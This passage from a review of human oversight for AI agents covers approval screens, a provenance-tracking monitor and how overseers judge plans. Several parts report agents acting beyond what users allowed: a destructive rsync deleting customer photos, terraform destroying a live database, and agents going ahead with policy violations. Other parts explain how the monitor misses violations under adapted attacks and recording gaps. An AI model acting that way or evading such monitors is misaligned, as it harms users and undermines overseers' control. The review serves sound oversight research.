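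Earlier steps can also make an action safer than it looks. The rsync command would not have deleted the customers' photographs if the agent had first downloaded `uploads` into the laptop's `site` folder, because that folder would then have contained a copy of every photograph. The approval screen would show the same command either way.

### Violations that only the history reveals

Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if the tool call alone reveals it, for example by naming someone the user has ruled out as a recipient. A cumulative violation shows only when the call is compared with earlier events or with the material a file was made from. Highlighting the recipient's name would expose a local violation, but it wouldn't help with the invoices, because the auditor is the right recipient. Similarly, in the case of the lost teaching database, `terraform destroy` threatened the live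 system only because the agent had earlier replaced the record of what Terraform was managing.

An agent's steps can add up to a violation even without an attacker. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to read a document meant for business partners, then read a confidential quarterly report, and then email a partner a summary of both. Reading each document is harmless, but the email breaks company policy. Wu and Gong tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 cases in which the facts that made an action forbidden were hidden from the model. Each model went ahead in at least 54 cases, so an overseer can't count on the agent to raise the problem.

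In some of those cases, an overseer would miss the problem even after reading the entire history. In one, a user asks the agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a "Team Reference Sheet" with pay guidance, which the personnel department put there temporarily. The agent's steps don't show that the sheet is restricted. That information is in the company's access rules, so the approval screen would have to get it from there.

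A complete log would contain the evidence of any violation that the history reveals, but the overseer would still have to find and interpret it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that approvers already have to keep track of the agent's goals, current state and previous actions, and that current interfaces aren't designed to support this load on memory. With a log of the invoice task, the overseer would have to notice the line about raw rows among many unrelated ones, work out that the rows ended up in the attachment, and remember that the user had asked for totals only.

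### How the Cumulative Consent Ledger works

Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger to piece together an agent's earlier steps for the overseer. It combines an approval screen with a monitoring program. The program records each tool call's arguments, the files and recipients involved, and the observed effects, without relying on the agent's account of its work.

From these records, the monitor builds a graph of where files came from and who has access to them. Its links mean "derived from", "copied to" or "granted access to". When the agent writes a new file, the monitor gives it the ancestry of every input it observed. If L(z) stands for the ancestry of a file z, and the agent makes z′ from the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the rule is:

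L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file's ancestry includes everything in the ancestries of its inputs. The rule is deliberately cautious, since it counts inputs that may have contributed nothing to the new file. It keeps `report.csv` connected to the raw invoices even if the agent copies or renames the report.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that when a language model reads several labeled inputs, the only current option is to assume that the output carries all their labels. Eventually every piece of data may carry every label, which would make the labels useless. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a more permissive method that identifies which messages influenced a model's response, then has the model write the response again using only those messages.

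Ancestry alone also can't distinguish the forbidden file from the summary totals the user wanted, because both come from the raw rows. Hossain and colleagues therefore have the monitor check the "summary totals only" restriction against how the file was derived, including whether the agent added up the rows or copied them.

Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the combined effect of the action and the steps behind it, then reaches one of three verdicts:

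- **Unknown**, if the record of the relevant history is incomplete.
- **Violation**, if the record is complete and the effect breaks the user's restrictions.
- **Allowed**, in all other cases.

Suppose the agent creates `report.csv` with a script, but the monitor can't see which files the script read. `report.csv` might contain totals or raw rows. Labeling it allowed would give false reassurance, and labeling it a violation would accuse the agent of something the monitor hasn't observed. Labeling it "unknown" indicates to the overseer or the software that evidence is missing.

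The approval screen quotes the user's original restriction at the top, followed by the file's history and the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from the monitor's records. Just above the buttons is a statement that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the action would send it to the approved auditor. The screen highlights the two earlier events that support the statement, and the overseer can open them. It doesn't display a verdict, so the overseer still has to decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

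Totals are also "built from" invoice rows, so a hurried overseer might assume the file contains only totals and approve it. "The attachment contains the individual invoice rows" would make that mistake less likely, provided the monitor had recorded the copying.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a related safeguard in ChatGPT called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. For the invoices, showing the rows themselves might be clearer than describing where they came from, at least if there were few enough to read.

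### The experiment with four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a complete chronological log. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but connected the relevant events and stated their combined consequence.

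Each person judged six harmful and six harmless proposals, for a total of 960 decisions across all participants. The tasks had up to 12 steps and involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Some violations were local and others were cumulative.

| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median decision time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
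| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The workload scores come from a standard questionnaire where higher numbers mean a more demanding task. People found both the log and the ledger much more demanding than the short description, and took at least twice as long to decide with either one.

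Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The first two interfaces showed neither the user's restriction nor the history, so people had little chance of recognizing a cumulative violation, however carefully they read. The third interface added both at once, so it is unclear how much of its benefit came from the history and how much from reminding people of the restriction.

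Comparing the log with the ledger is the best test of the effect of organization, because both contain the same facts. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe proposals with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between participants, scenarios and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 points (the 95% credible interval). With 20 people per interface, the study was too small to settle whether the ledger reduces unsafe approvals.

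After adjustment, comprehension was 5.1 points higher with the ledger, but the interval also includes zero (−4.1 to 14.8). The evidence on speed is slightly stronger. People decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). The ledger probably saved them some of the work of connecting events, though they still had to read the evidence.

People approved a smaller share of legitimate proposals with each successive format, from the short description to the ledger. They may therefore have refused harmful proposals more often partly because they had become more willing to refuse any proposal.

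### Separating discrimination from readiness to refuse

Signal detection theory distinguishes between changes in how well people tell good actions from bad ones and changes in how much evidence they require before they decide. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people checking AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures of performance can miss changes in how much evidence people require.

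The theory assumes that each proposal seems dangerous to the overseer to some degree. Harmful proposals seem more dangerous on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The overseer refuses any proposal that seems dangerous enough to pass a threshold. A better display reduces the overlap, so the overseer can refuse more harmful proposals without refusing more harmless ones. Lowering the threshold makes the overseer refuse more of both.

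Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas for both quantities. Let H be the share of unsafe proposals that people refuse, and F the share of harmless proposals that they refuse. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups:

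d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A d′ of zero means that people can't tell harmful proposals from harmless ones. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point between the groups:

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

With H and F defined as refusals, a positive c means people lean toward approving and a negative c means they lean toward refusing.

With the short description, people refused 54 of 120 unsafe proposals and 10 of 120 harmless ones. H is therefore 0.450 and F is 0.083, which gives z(H) = −0.126 and z(F) = −1.383. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives a d′ of about 1.26, and c is about 0.75. With the ledger, people refused 91 unsafe proposals and 17 harmless ones, so z(H) is 0.701 and z(F) is −1.073. In this case, d′ is about 1.77 and c is about 0.19.

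| Interface | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 0.450 | 0.083 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| With exact arguments | 0.567 | 0.100 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| With restriction and log | 0.675 | 0.125 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 0.758 | 0.142 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People with more informative displays were better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones, and they also refused more readily. Even with the ledger, they leaned slightly toward approving. If the threshold had moved from 0.75 to 0.19 without an improvement in d′, the formulas predict that people would have approved about 33% of harmful proposals and 79% of harmless ones. They actually approved 24% and 86%, so greater caution doesn't explain the whole improvement.

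These calculations are only illustrative because they pool the decisions of 20 people per interface. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend pooling only when people have similar sensitivity and response bias, and we can't tell from the published totals whether these participants did. Calculating d′ for each person would also be difficult, because someone who refused all six harmful proposals would have an H of 1, for which z is infinite, and researchers would need to apply a correction. The formulas also assume that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and researchers can't test this assumption using only decisions to allow or refuse.

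In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models act as overseers and check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models could always see a review that exposed the problem, and they caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations whether or not they also saw an account of how the recommendation was made. But longer accounts made some of them reject more good recommendations. The worst-affected model's rate of wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while the two Claude models' rates barely changed.

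Wrong rejections fell sharply when each review had a label naming the restaurant it described. People may react differently to long accounts, but they too need to know which action or file a piece of evidence concerns. The ledger shows this by highlighting the events behind its statement.

### Confidence and the Brier score

Hossain and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in their decisions and scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who is 90% confident scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if they are right and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if they are wrong. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

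The average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.187 with exact arguments, 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues conclude that people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the ledger than with the log. But the Brier score also improves when people make more correct decisions. Accuracy was 68.3% with the short description and 80.8% with the ledger. If people had always stated those percentages as their confidence, they would have scored 0.216 and 0.155, a fall of 0.061. The actual fall was 0.067, so greater accuracy could account for nearly all of it.

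An average across all decisions can also hide people's misplaced confidence in their wrong decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found this with their clearer display. To rule it out, researchers would have to report separately how confident people were when they approved harmful proposals.

### When several steps are linked

The ledger did no better than the log on violations that depended on links across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such proposals with each display. For cumulative violations as a whole, they approved 22 of 80 with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log. These numbers are small and the categories overlap, so they only suggest a possible weakness in how the ledger shows links across steps.

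A single statement may leave out too much of a long chain of steps. For example, an agent might copy invoice rows into a working sheet, use the sheet to make a table, paste the table into a document and convert the document to a PDF. An overseer who reads only "The PDF was built from raw invoice rows" can't tell whether the rows are still intact after those steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram of the file's origins or a step-by-step derivation, but they didn't test either.

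Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested a similar diagram on finished work. Their system, Trace2Flow, turns the record of an agent's run into a graph of steps and the data passing between them. Twenty regular users of agents each reviewed two or three tasks and judged whether the agent had completed them correctly. They used an ordinary chat interface, sometimes with the graph added.

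| Error in the task | Correct judgments with chat | Correct judgments with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| No step saved non-fiction books to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
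| All tasks | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The graph helped most when an error changed the visible route of the data, as with the swapped articles. It helped less with the duplicate reviews, where people had to notice a missing link between two steps that were both on screen. It also added little for the fictional place, because the step that checked the candidate's location was there and only its conclusion was wrong.

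People did best when they compared sources, for example by checking the output against the original request. They judged correctly in 17 of the 23 sessions where they did this, but in only 1 of the 10 where they checked the output alone. A graph used for approval should therefore show the user's request beside it, as the ledger does.

However, every task in the comparison contained an error, so someone who always answered "not completed correctly" would have had a perfect score. We therefore can't tell whether the graph made people better at distinguishing correct tasks from incorrect ones or more suspicious of all of them. Including some correct tasks would have allowed Wu and colleagues to separate the two by calculating d′ and c. People did remember more of the agent's steps with the graph and answered more questions about the process correctly (82% compared with 57%), which is better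 evidence that it improved their understanding.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang et al., 2026) addresses much longer records, from research tasks that run for hours. Its system links each output to the decisions that produced it and to the original goal, and shows which directions the agent abandoned. Fourteen researchers reported that the agent's decisions were clearer and their workload lower than with an ordinary chat and file display, even though both interfaces gave access to the complete record. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether people would catch more harmful actions.

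### When the monitor misses something

Participants in the ledger experiment saw only correct statements of consequence. In practice, the monitor has to identify the consequences itself, and an overseer who trusts an incomplete statement may be worse off than one who reads the log. Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether people catch wrong statements, though they call for such a study.

They tested the monitor separately, on 120 harmful actions and 120 harmless ones. It identified 107 of the harmful actions as violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among the harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It caught 38 of 40 local violations but only 69 of 80 cumulative ones, which are also the hardest for people to see.

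Tracking origins helped the monitor catch many more violations. It caught 48 of the 80 cumulative violations without the links between files, and 16 without any accumulated history. Without the user's restrictions, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. Attacks adapted to evade the monitor reduced the number caught to 60, and gaps in the recorded events reduced it to 51.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small, older models acting as agents. When the monitor blocked both violations and unknowns, runs with a harmful effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

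Blocking every unknown also stops harmless work when the record has gaps. In the test with missing events, agents completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to an overseer with a description of the missing evidence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise describes a role for human authorization where strict rules would stop an agent from releasing information it legitimately needs to share. For `report.csv`, the request could state that the monitor can't identify which files the script read, and let the overseer open the attachment to see whether it contains totals or invoice rows.

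## Approving a plan before it runs

Plan approval lets an overseer object before the agent changes any files, whereas a record of earlier steps shows only what the agent has already done.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a typical plan-approval interface for Microsoft Excel, described in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*. While planning, the agent can read the spreadsheet but not change it. It asks about anything ambiguous, then lists up to seven one-sentence steps without technical details. The user can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps, or ask the agent to do it. The agent starts work when the user presses "Execute Plan". The user can also run just the first few steps and look at the result before continuing.

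Programming agents work similarly. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) explores the code, writes a plan, and waits for the user to approve it or send it back. Approval can also determine what the user sees later, so the plan may be the last thing they read before the work is finished. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), users who accept a plan in Claude Code also choose whether to review each edit or let the agent continue in a more automatic mode. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers said a strong plan let them stop monitoring their agents, in one case "for days without interruption".

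People who can change a plan before it runs don't necessarily do so. Kumar and colleagues had 24 spreadsheet users complete one task with a plan and one without. Only ten changed the first plan, two of them by editing it directly, although 14 praised the ability to edit. Participants preferred working with a plan on most measures, but their finished spreadsheets were similar either way.

On average, participants stated 4.1 requirements per task in answer to the agent's questions and 0.7 after seeing its plan. The questions came first, so participants had fewer requirements left to add when they saw the plan, but it is also easier to answer a question than to notice that a plan has left something out. The tasks, such as making a household budget, had no planted errors, so we can't tell whether the people who accepted the first plan missed anything.

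### What a plan leaves out

A plan usually omits the exact arguments of the tool calls, so it can leave out as much as a vague paraphrase of a command. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plan files in open-source projects most often contain implementation steps, the files and locations involved, and ways to test the result. A plan for the website update could describe all of these correctly without mentioning the customers' photographs.

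Some choices in a plan depend on what the agent finds when it runs. "Fix any broken links" might mean correcting one address or removing a whole page, and the agent can't know which until it has looked. A user who approves that step is approving a decision the agent hasn't made yet. This also limits what a diagram can show before the plan runs. The graph that Wu and colleagues tested could show a missing link between two steps because the agent had already run them.

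Plans also change while the agent is carrying them out. The programming agent described above can draw up a new plan if a test fails or two pieces of software conflict. Suppose the shop owner's upload fails because the server's disk is full, and the agent adds a step to free space by deleting the largest files, which could well be the photographs. Unless the interface requires a new approval, the agent will act on the one the owner gave for a different plan.

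### An experiment with everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how people handle plans for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so its error rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the way people reacted to its plans is more informative.

The 248 participants, recruited online, were divided into four groups. One group could edit the plan before the agent started. Another could check each tool call as the agent worked, and approve it, give feedback or replace it with their own. The third group could do both, and the fourth could do neither and accepted the agent's work.

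Three of the six plans had flaws. In one of these, the user had asked to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one main step. The system turned each main step into exactly one tool call, as a tutorial had explained to participants, so without a correction the agent missed one transaction.

He and colleagues asked all participants whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could produce a correct outcome. The trust figures in the table cover the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans and were calculated from the published group averages.

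| Task | Plan quality (1 to 5) | Trusted the plan | Correct result with no involvement | Correct result with involvement in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 86% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

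These participants trusted the flawed plans as often as the perfect ones, in 333 of 381 judgments for each, so their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was zero. The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, which, if anything, should have made participants more wary.

Some of this trust was justified. He and colleagues count trusting the plan for the credit card bill as a mistake, but the agent working alone paid the bill correctly 78% of the time. The plan for the trip to Japan was perfect, but the agent usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across the experiment, 235 of the 717 attempts that started from a perfect plan still failed. Nearly half of those failures came from a wrong argument in a tool call, which nobody could have seen in the plan.

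Editing raised the average quality of the currency exchange plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, but it made all three perfect plans worse. The alarm-setting plan's average fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other. Among people who could edit the plan but not check the tool calls, 47% of results were correct, compared with 54% for people who did neither and 56% for people who did both. These overall differences weren't statistically significant.

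Checking tool calls helped most with the trip to Japan, because the unsuitable itinerary appeared on the screen. Even so, fewer than a quarter of the people who could check the calls ended up with a correct result. Neither editing plans nor checking calls made people better at judging when to trust the agent. Both added to their workload, and people who edited plans were less confident in the plans.

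### Why a plausible plan wins trust

He et al. think the plans' appearance misled people. Every plan had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

A reader can quickly check that each part of a request appears somewhere in the plan, and the currency plan passes that check because it mentions both transactions. To find the flaw, the reader has to work out what the software will do with the step that describes them. He et al. suggest showing the predicted tool call beside each step so that people can see what an edit would change. In the currency plan, a single call beside a step that describes two transactions would be a fairly visible clue.

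Another approach is to make people think about the plan before they accept it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans and finished drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving a final judgment, one group had to say what a step in the plan assumed. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

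People judged the flawed plans less accurately than the sound ones. People who answered questions about assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than those who answered what-if questions, though people rated the what-if questions more helpful. But neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that such questions help.

The paper's adjusted analysis reports that questions about assumptions made accurate judgments less likely and that people did better on the flawed plans. The raw results show the opposite on both points, so the researchers may have swapped the labels for accurate and inaccurate answers. The participants had also seen a draft that followed the plan, errors included, whereas an overseer approving a plan before it runs has only the plan.

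### Checks during the work

If a plan can't settle everything in advance, the agent could stop for checks along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) works out when those checks save the most time. Each check takes a little time, but a mistake found late takes longer to trace and leaves the agent with more steps to redo.

The calculation starts with the probability p that the agent gets each step right. If the user has verified everything up to step i, the chance that the first mistake comes at step m is:

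pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₘ₋₁ × (1 − pₘ)

In the image-editing task, the researchers assumed 12 steps, each with a 91% chance of success. The chance of completing all 12 without a mistake is 0.91¹², or about 32%. The chance of a mistake in the first four steps is 31%, and with no check until the end, the agent could take as many as 11 more steps that build on that mistake. The method works backward from the last step, adds up the expected time for checking, finding mistakes and redoing work, and picks the schedule of checks with the lowest total.

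Zhou and colleagues tried this with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks along the way, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. Almost all of the benefit came from tasks with early mistakes, which the checks shortened by about 29%. When the mistake came late, the checks made tasks 4.5% longer.

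Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. The experiment measured only time and opinions, so it doesn't show that participants understood the agent's work better. The method used to schedule the checks also assumes that users will recognize a wrong result when they look at it. Participants spent 38% less time on each check because they only had to consider the most recent steps. That might make mistakes easier to see, or it might mean people looked less carefully.

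The researchers had earlier evidence that users don't always recognize mistakes. They had watched eight people supervise real agents through five tasks each, and in five of the 40 trials the person failed to identify an error. In three of those, people playing the cooking game saw that something had gone wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself. The most common agent error was a mismatch between the description of an action and the action. One log listed July 4 as the start date the agent had selected, while the screenshot showed July 9. Even a user who prefers frequent checks could approve the wrong date by relying on the log.

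These checks also come after the steps have run. That works for a shopping cart, where the agent can swap one item for another, but after the rsync command the photographs would already be gone. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. For a deletion, the check has to happen before the command runs.

### Order and detail in robot plans

Robotics researchers began studying how to explain plans earlier than software agent researchers did, because a robot's mistakes can break things. Their experiments vary the order and level of detail of the explanations, which most studies of software agents hold fixed.

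Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, simulated a warehouse robot that described its plan one step at a time. Ten participants tried to work out which of three possible goals the robot had. When the robot described the steps in the order it would carry them out, it typically began with "I will navigate to the central corridor", which was true of almost any plan. In another version, it began with the steps that best distinguished its plan from the alternatives, such as "I will grab a red circle".

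When participants heard the most informative steps first, they identified the goal correctly 85% of the time after about a fifth of the plan, or roughly two steps. To do as well, they needed to hear about half of the plan when the steps came in reverse order, and almost all of it when the steps came in plan order.

To choose which steps to mention, the software looks for the description o with the highest value of:

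log P(o | robot's plan) − log (average of P(o | plan) over the plans the listener considers possible)

Suppose the shop owner can imagine four equally likely ways to update the website, and only one deletes anything. To simplify, let P be 1 if a plan contains the step and 0 if it doesn't. All four plans copy the new pages, so mentioning the copying gives log₂ 1 − log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information. Mentioning the deletion gives log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits, so the deletion should come first.

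That depends on correctly predicting what the owner expects. If the software predicts that the owner wants the server to match the laptop, it will treat the deletion as expected and put it near the bottom. The participants also only had to recognize a goal from a short list. An owner could know that the agent's goal is to publish a website and still not know what will be lost in the process.

*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares levels of detail in a robot's plan. Its system turns a request such as "clean the table" into a plan for a two-armed robot. A broad step such as "pick and place" expands into nine basic movements. Users can try the plan in a simulation before the robot moves. The 35 participants each used three versions of the system: one with no visible plan, one with only the broad steps, and one that also let them open, step through and edit the basic movements.

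The average transparency rating rose from 4.34 with no plan to 4.77 with the full version. Broad steps alone made no significant difference. Because the full version combined more detail with editing and playback, the experiment can't show that seeing the basic steps was enough to raise the rating. Participants found the full version more work than the broad steps, especially for the easiest task. They completed the tasks about equally well in all three conditions.

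In Polaris, an earlier system, users set goals for a household robot and software filled in the actions. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2024), in *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots*, gave 17 of 32 participants a Plan Visualizer that showed those actions in order on a map. These participants' plans for tidying dishes left significantly less work for a person to do than the other participants' plans, but were not significantly better on the other measures of plan quality.

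Eight of the 17 participants used the visualizer as intended, and their plans could achieve 3.6 of the four objectives on average. Four hardly used it or never opened it, and averaged 0.75. Two relied on it heavily but couldn't fix the errors, and averaged 0.5. The visualizer may not have caused these differences, since people who knew more about robots also made better plans.

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate explanations of a robot's route. Some listed every move and others only the critical ones, meaning those where the best and worst available choices led to sufficiently different results. In one example, this cut seven moves to four. People spent less time on the shorter explanations but felt they understood less. Adding a reason to a move, such as "because it leads to the shortest route",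 raised their ratings. The ratings don't show whether anyone would have spotted a bad route.

### The website update in three steps and in ten

The owner of the shop's website might see either of these plans for the same work.

| Three-step plan | Ten-step plan |
|---|---|
| 1. Check the new pages | 1. List the files in `site`<br>2. Test the links between pages<br>3. Shrink any oversized images |
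| 2. Publish them to the server | 4. Connect to `web`<br>5. Check the free disk space<br>6. Compare `site` with `/var/www/`<br>7. Copy new and changed files<br>8. Remove files that are not in `site`<br>9. Set the file permissions |
| 3. Check the live website | 10. Open the home page |

The three-step plan takes a few seconds to read and gives the owner no reason to object. It does not show whether the agent will keep or delete the photographs, so even an owner who reads it carefully will approve the deletion.

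The ten-step plan lists the deletion in step 8, between two technical chores. An owner who has found nothing to question in the first seven steps could easily skim the rest. A participant in He and colleagues' study called the plans "far, far too detailed in an unnecessary way", and people in Zhou and colleagues' study found long logs disorienting. "Remove files that are not in `site`" also sounds like tidying up, even to an owner who reads step 8 carefully.

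Adding more steps wouldn't solve this. A twenty-step plan could describe the network connection and the file permissions at length and still not mention the photographs. It makes more sense to give each step as much detail as its consequences deserve:

1. Check the new pages.
2. Copy them to the server and permanently delete everything else in its web folder, including 3,000 customer photographs that are not on this laptop.
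3. Check the live website.

This plan is still short, and the owner can't read step 2 without learning about the photographs. But the agent can write it only if it has looked at the server while planning, for example with a trial run of rsync. After looking, it could also ask, "The server has a folder of photographs that isn't on your laptop. Should I keep it?" Kumar and colleagues' participants directly answered 88 of the 99 questions their agent asked, so the owner would probably answer this one, and wouldn't have to find the mistake in a plan.

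The agent might not look, or might not realize that the folder matters. The harness could catch some of these cases by comparing the plan with the tool call. If the owner approved a plan that mentions no deletions and the trial run lists 3,000, the harness can stop the command and ask again.

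## What technical and non-technical overseers understand

If the harness stops the website update and prompts for approval again, the outcome depends partly on who responds. Three kinds of knowledge would help that person decide, but few people have all three.

| Knowledge | What it tells the overseer about the rsync command | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| The command language | It removes files on the server that have no counterpart on the laptop | A programmer |
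| The system the command will change | The server holds the only copy of the photographs | Whoever looks after the server |
| What the user wants | New pages online, with the photographs still there | The shop owner |

Knowing the command language helps an overseer understand the literal action. Knowing the system helps them foresee its consequences, and knowing the user's wishes lets them judge whether the action fits those wishes.

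A freelance programmer who has never logged in to the shop's server could explain every part of the command and still approve the loss of the photographs, much as Grigorev approved `terraform destroy` without realizing that it applied to the live database. A technical job doesn't guarantee knowledge of the command either, because someone who writes websites every day may never have used rsync.

### Programmers checking an agent's code

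Knowing programming languages still matters when an agent writes the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, 54 computer science students built a website for a tic-tac-toe variant with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. The researchers randomly gave half of them an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model.

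The students first took a 12-question quiz on the languages used for websites. Then, without warning, they got up to 12 questions about their own code, which they could no longer see except in short excerpts. Some questions tested whether they recognized the code. Others asked what a particular part was for, or how the game would behave if that part changed.

| Question about the student's own code | Average score with the agent | Average score with the chatbot |
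|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but most of their comprehension scores were lower. Among these students, quiz scores did not predict the website's accuracy but strongly predicted comprehension. After the researchers accounted for how students prompted the agent or reviewed its edits, each extra 10 points on the quiz was associated with five to six more comprehension points. Weaker programmers could therefore submit code as accurate as stronger programmers' code while understanding it less.

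Effort may matter as well as knowledge. Students who turned the requirements into technical instructions for the agent averaged 74% on comprehension, compared with 65% for those who pasted the requirements in, although the two groups had similar quiz scores. This result is tentative because only 27 students used the agent. The "novices" were computer science students, and participants averaged more than five years of coding experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about people like the shop owner.

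The last row of the table is the most relevant to approval requests, because an overseer has to predict effects more than recognize code. The two groups scored almost the same on the questions in that row. The researchers suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people can understand how a website behaves without knowing its code. If the second explanation is right, an overseer might be able to judge an action without following how the agent carries it out, provided the screen shows its effects.

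Those questions also showed students where to look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers no such hint. Each programmer used an agent to write six Python functions. Two of the six passed the automatic checks but had a silent defect, meaning they broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had warned all the programmers that the checks covered only basic functionality.

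Programmers who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, compared with 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are imprecise. They may also partly reflect skill at repairing code, since noticing a defect without fixing it didn't count. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

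In 34 of the 43 cases where programmers left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. By contrast, the students' ratings of how well they understood their code tracked their comprehension scores. People may be better at judging how well they understand a piece of code than whether it contains a mistake.

### What practitioners say they understand

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents at work and a later survey of 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agents' behavior, 24.3% said partly and 0.9% said not at all. But 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. The interviewees were less confident, and almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. An interviewer can ask what someone means by "understand", which may account for some of the difference.

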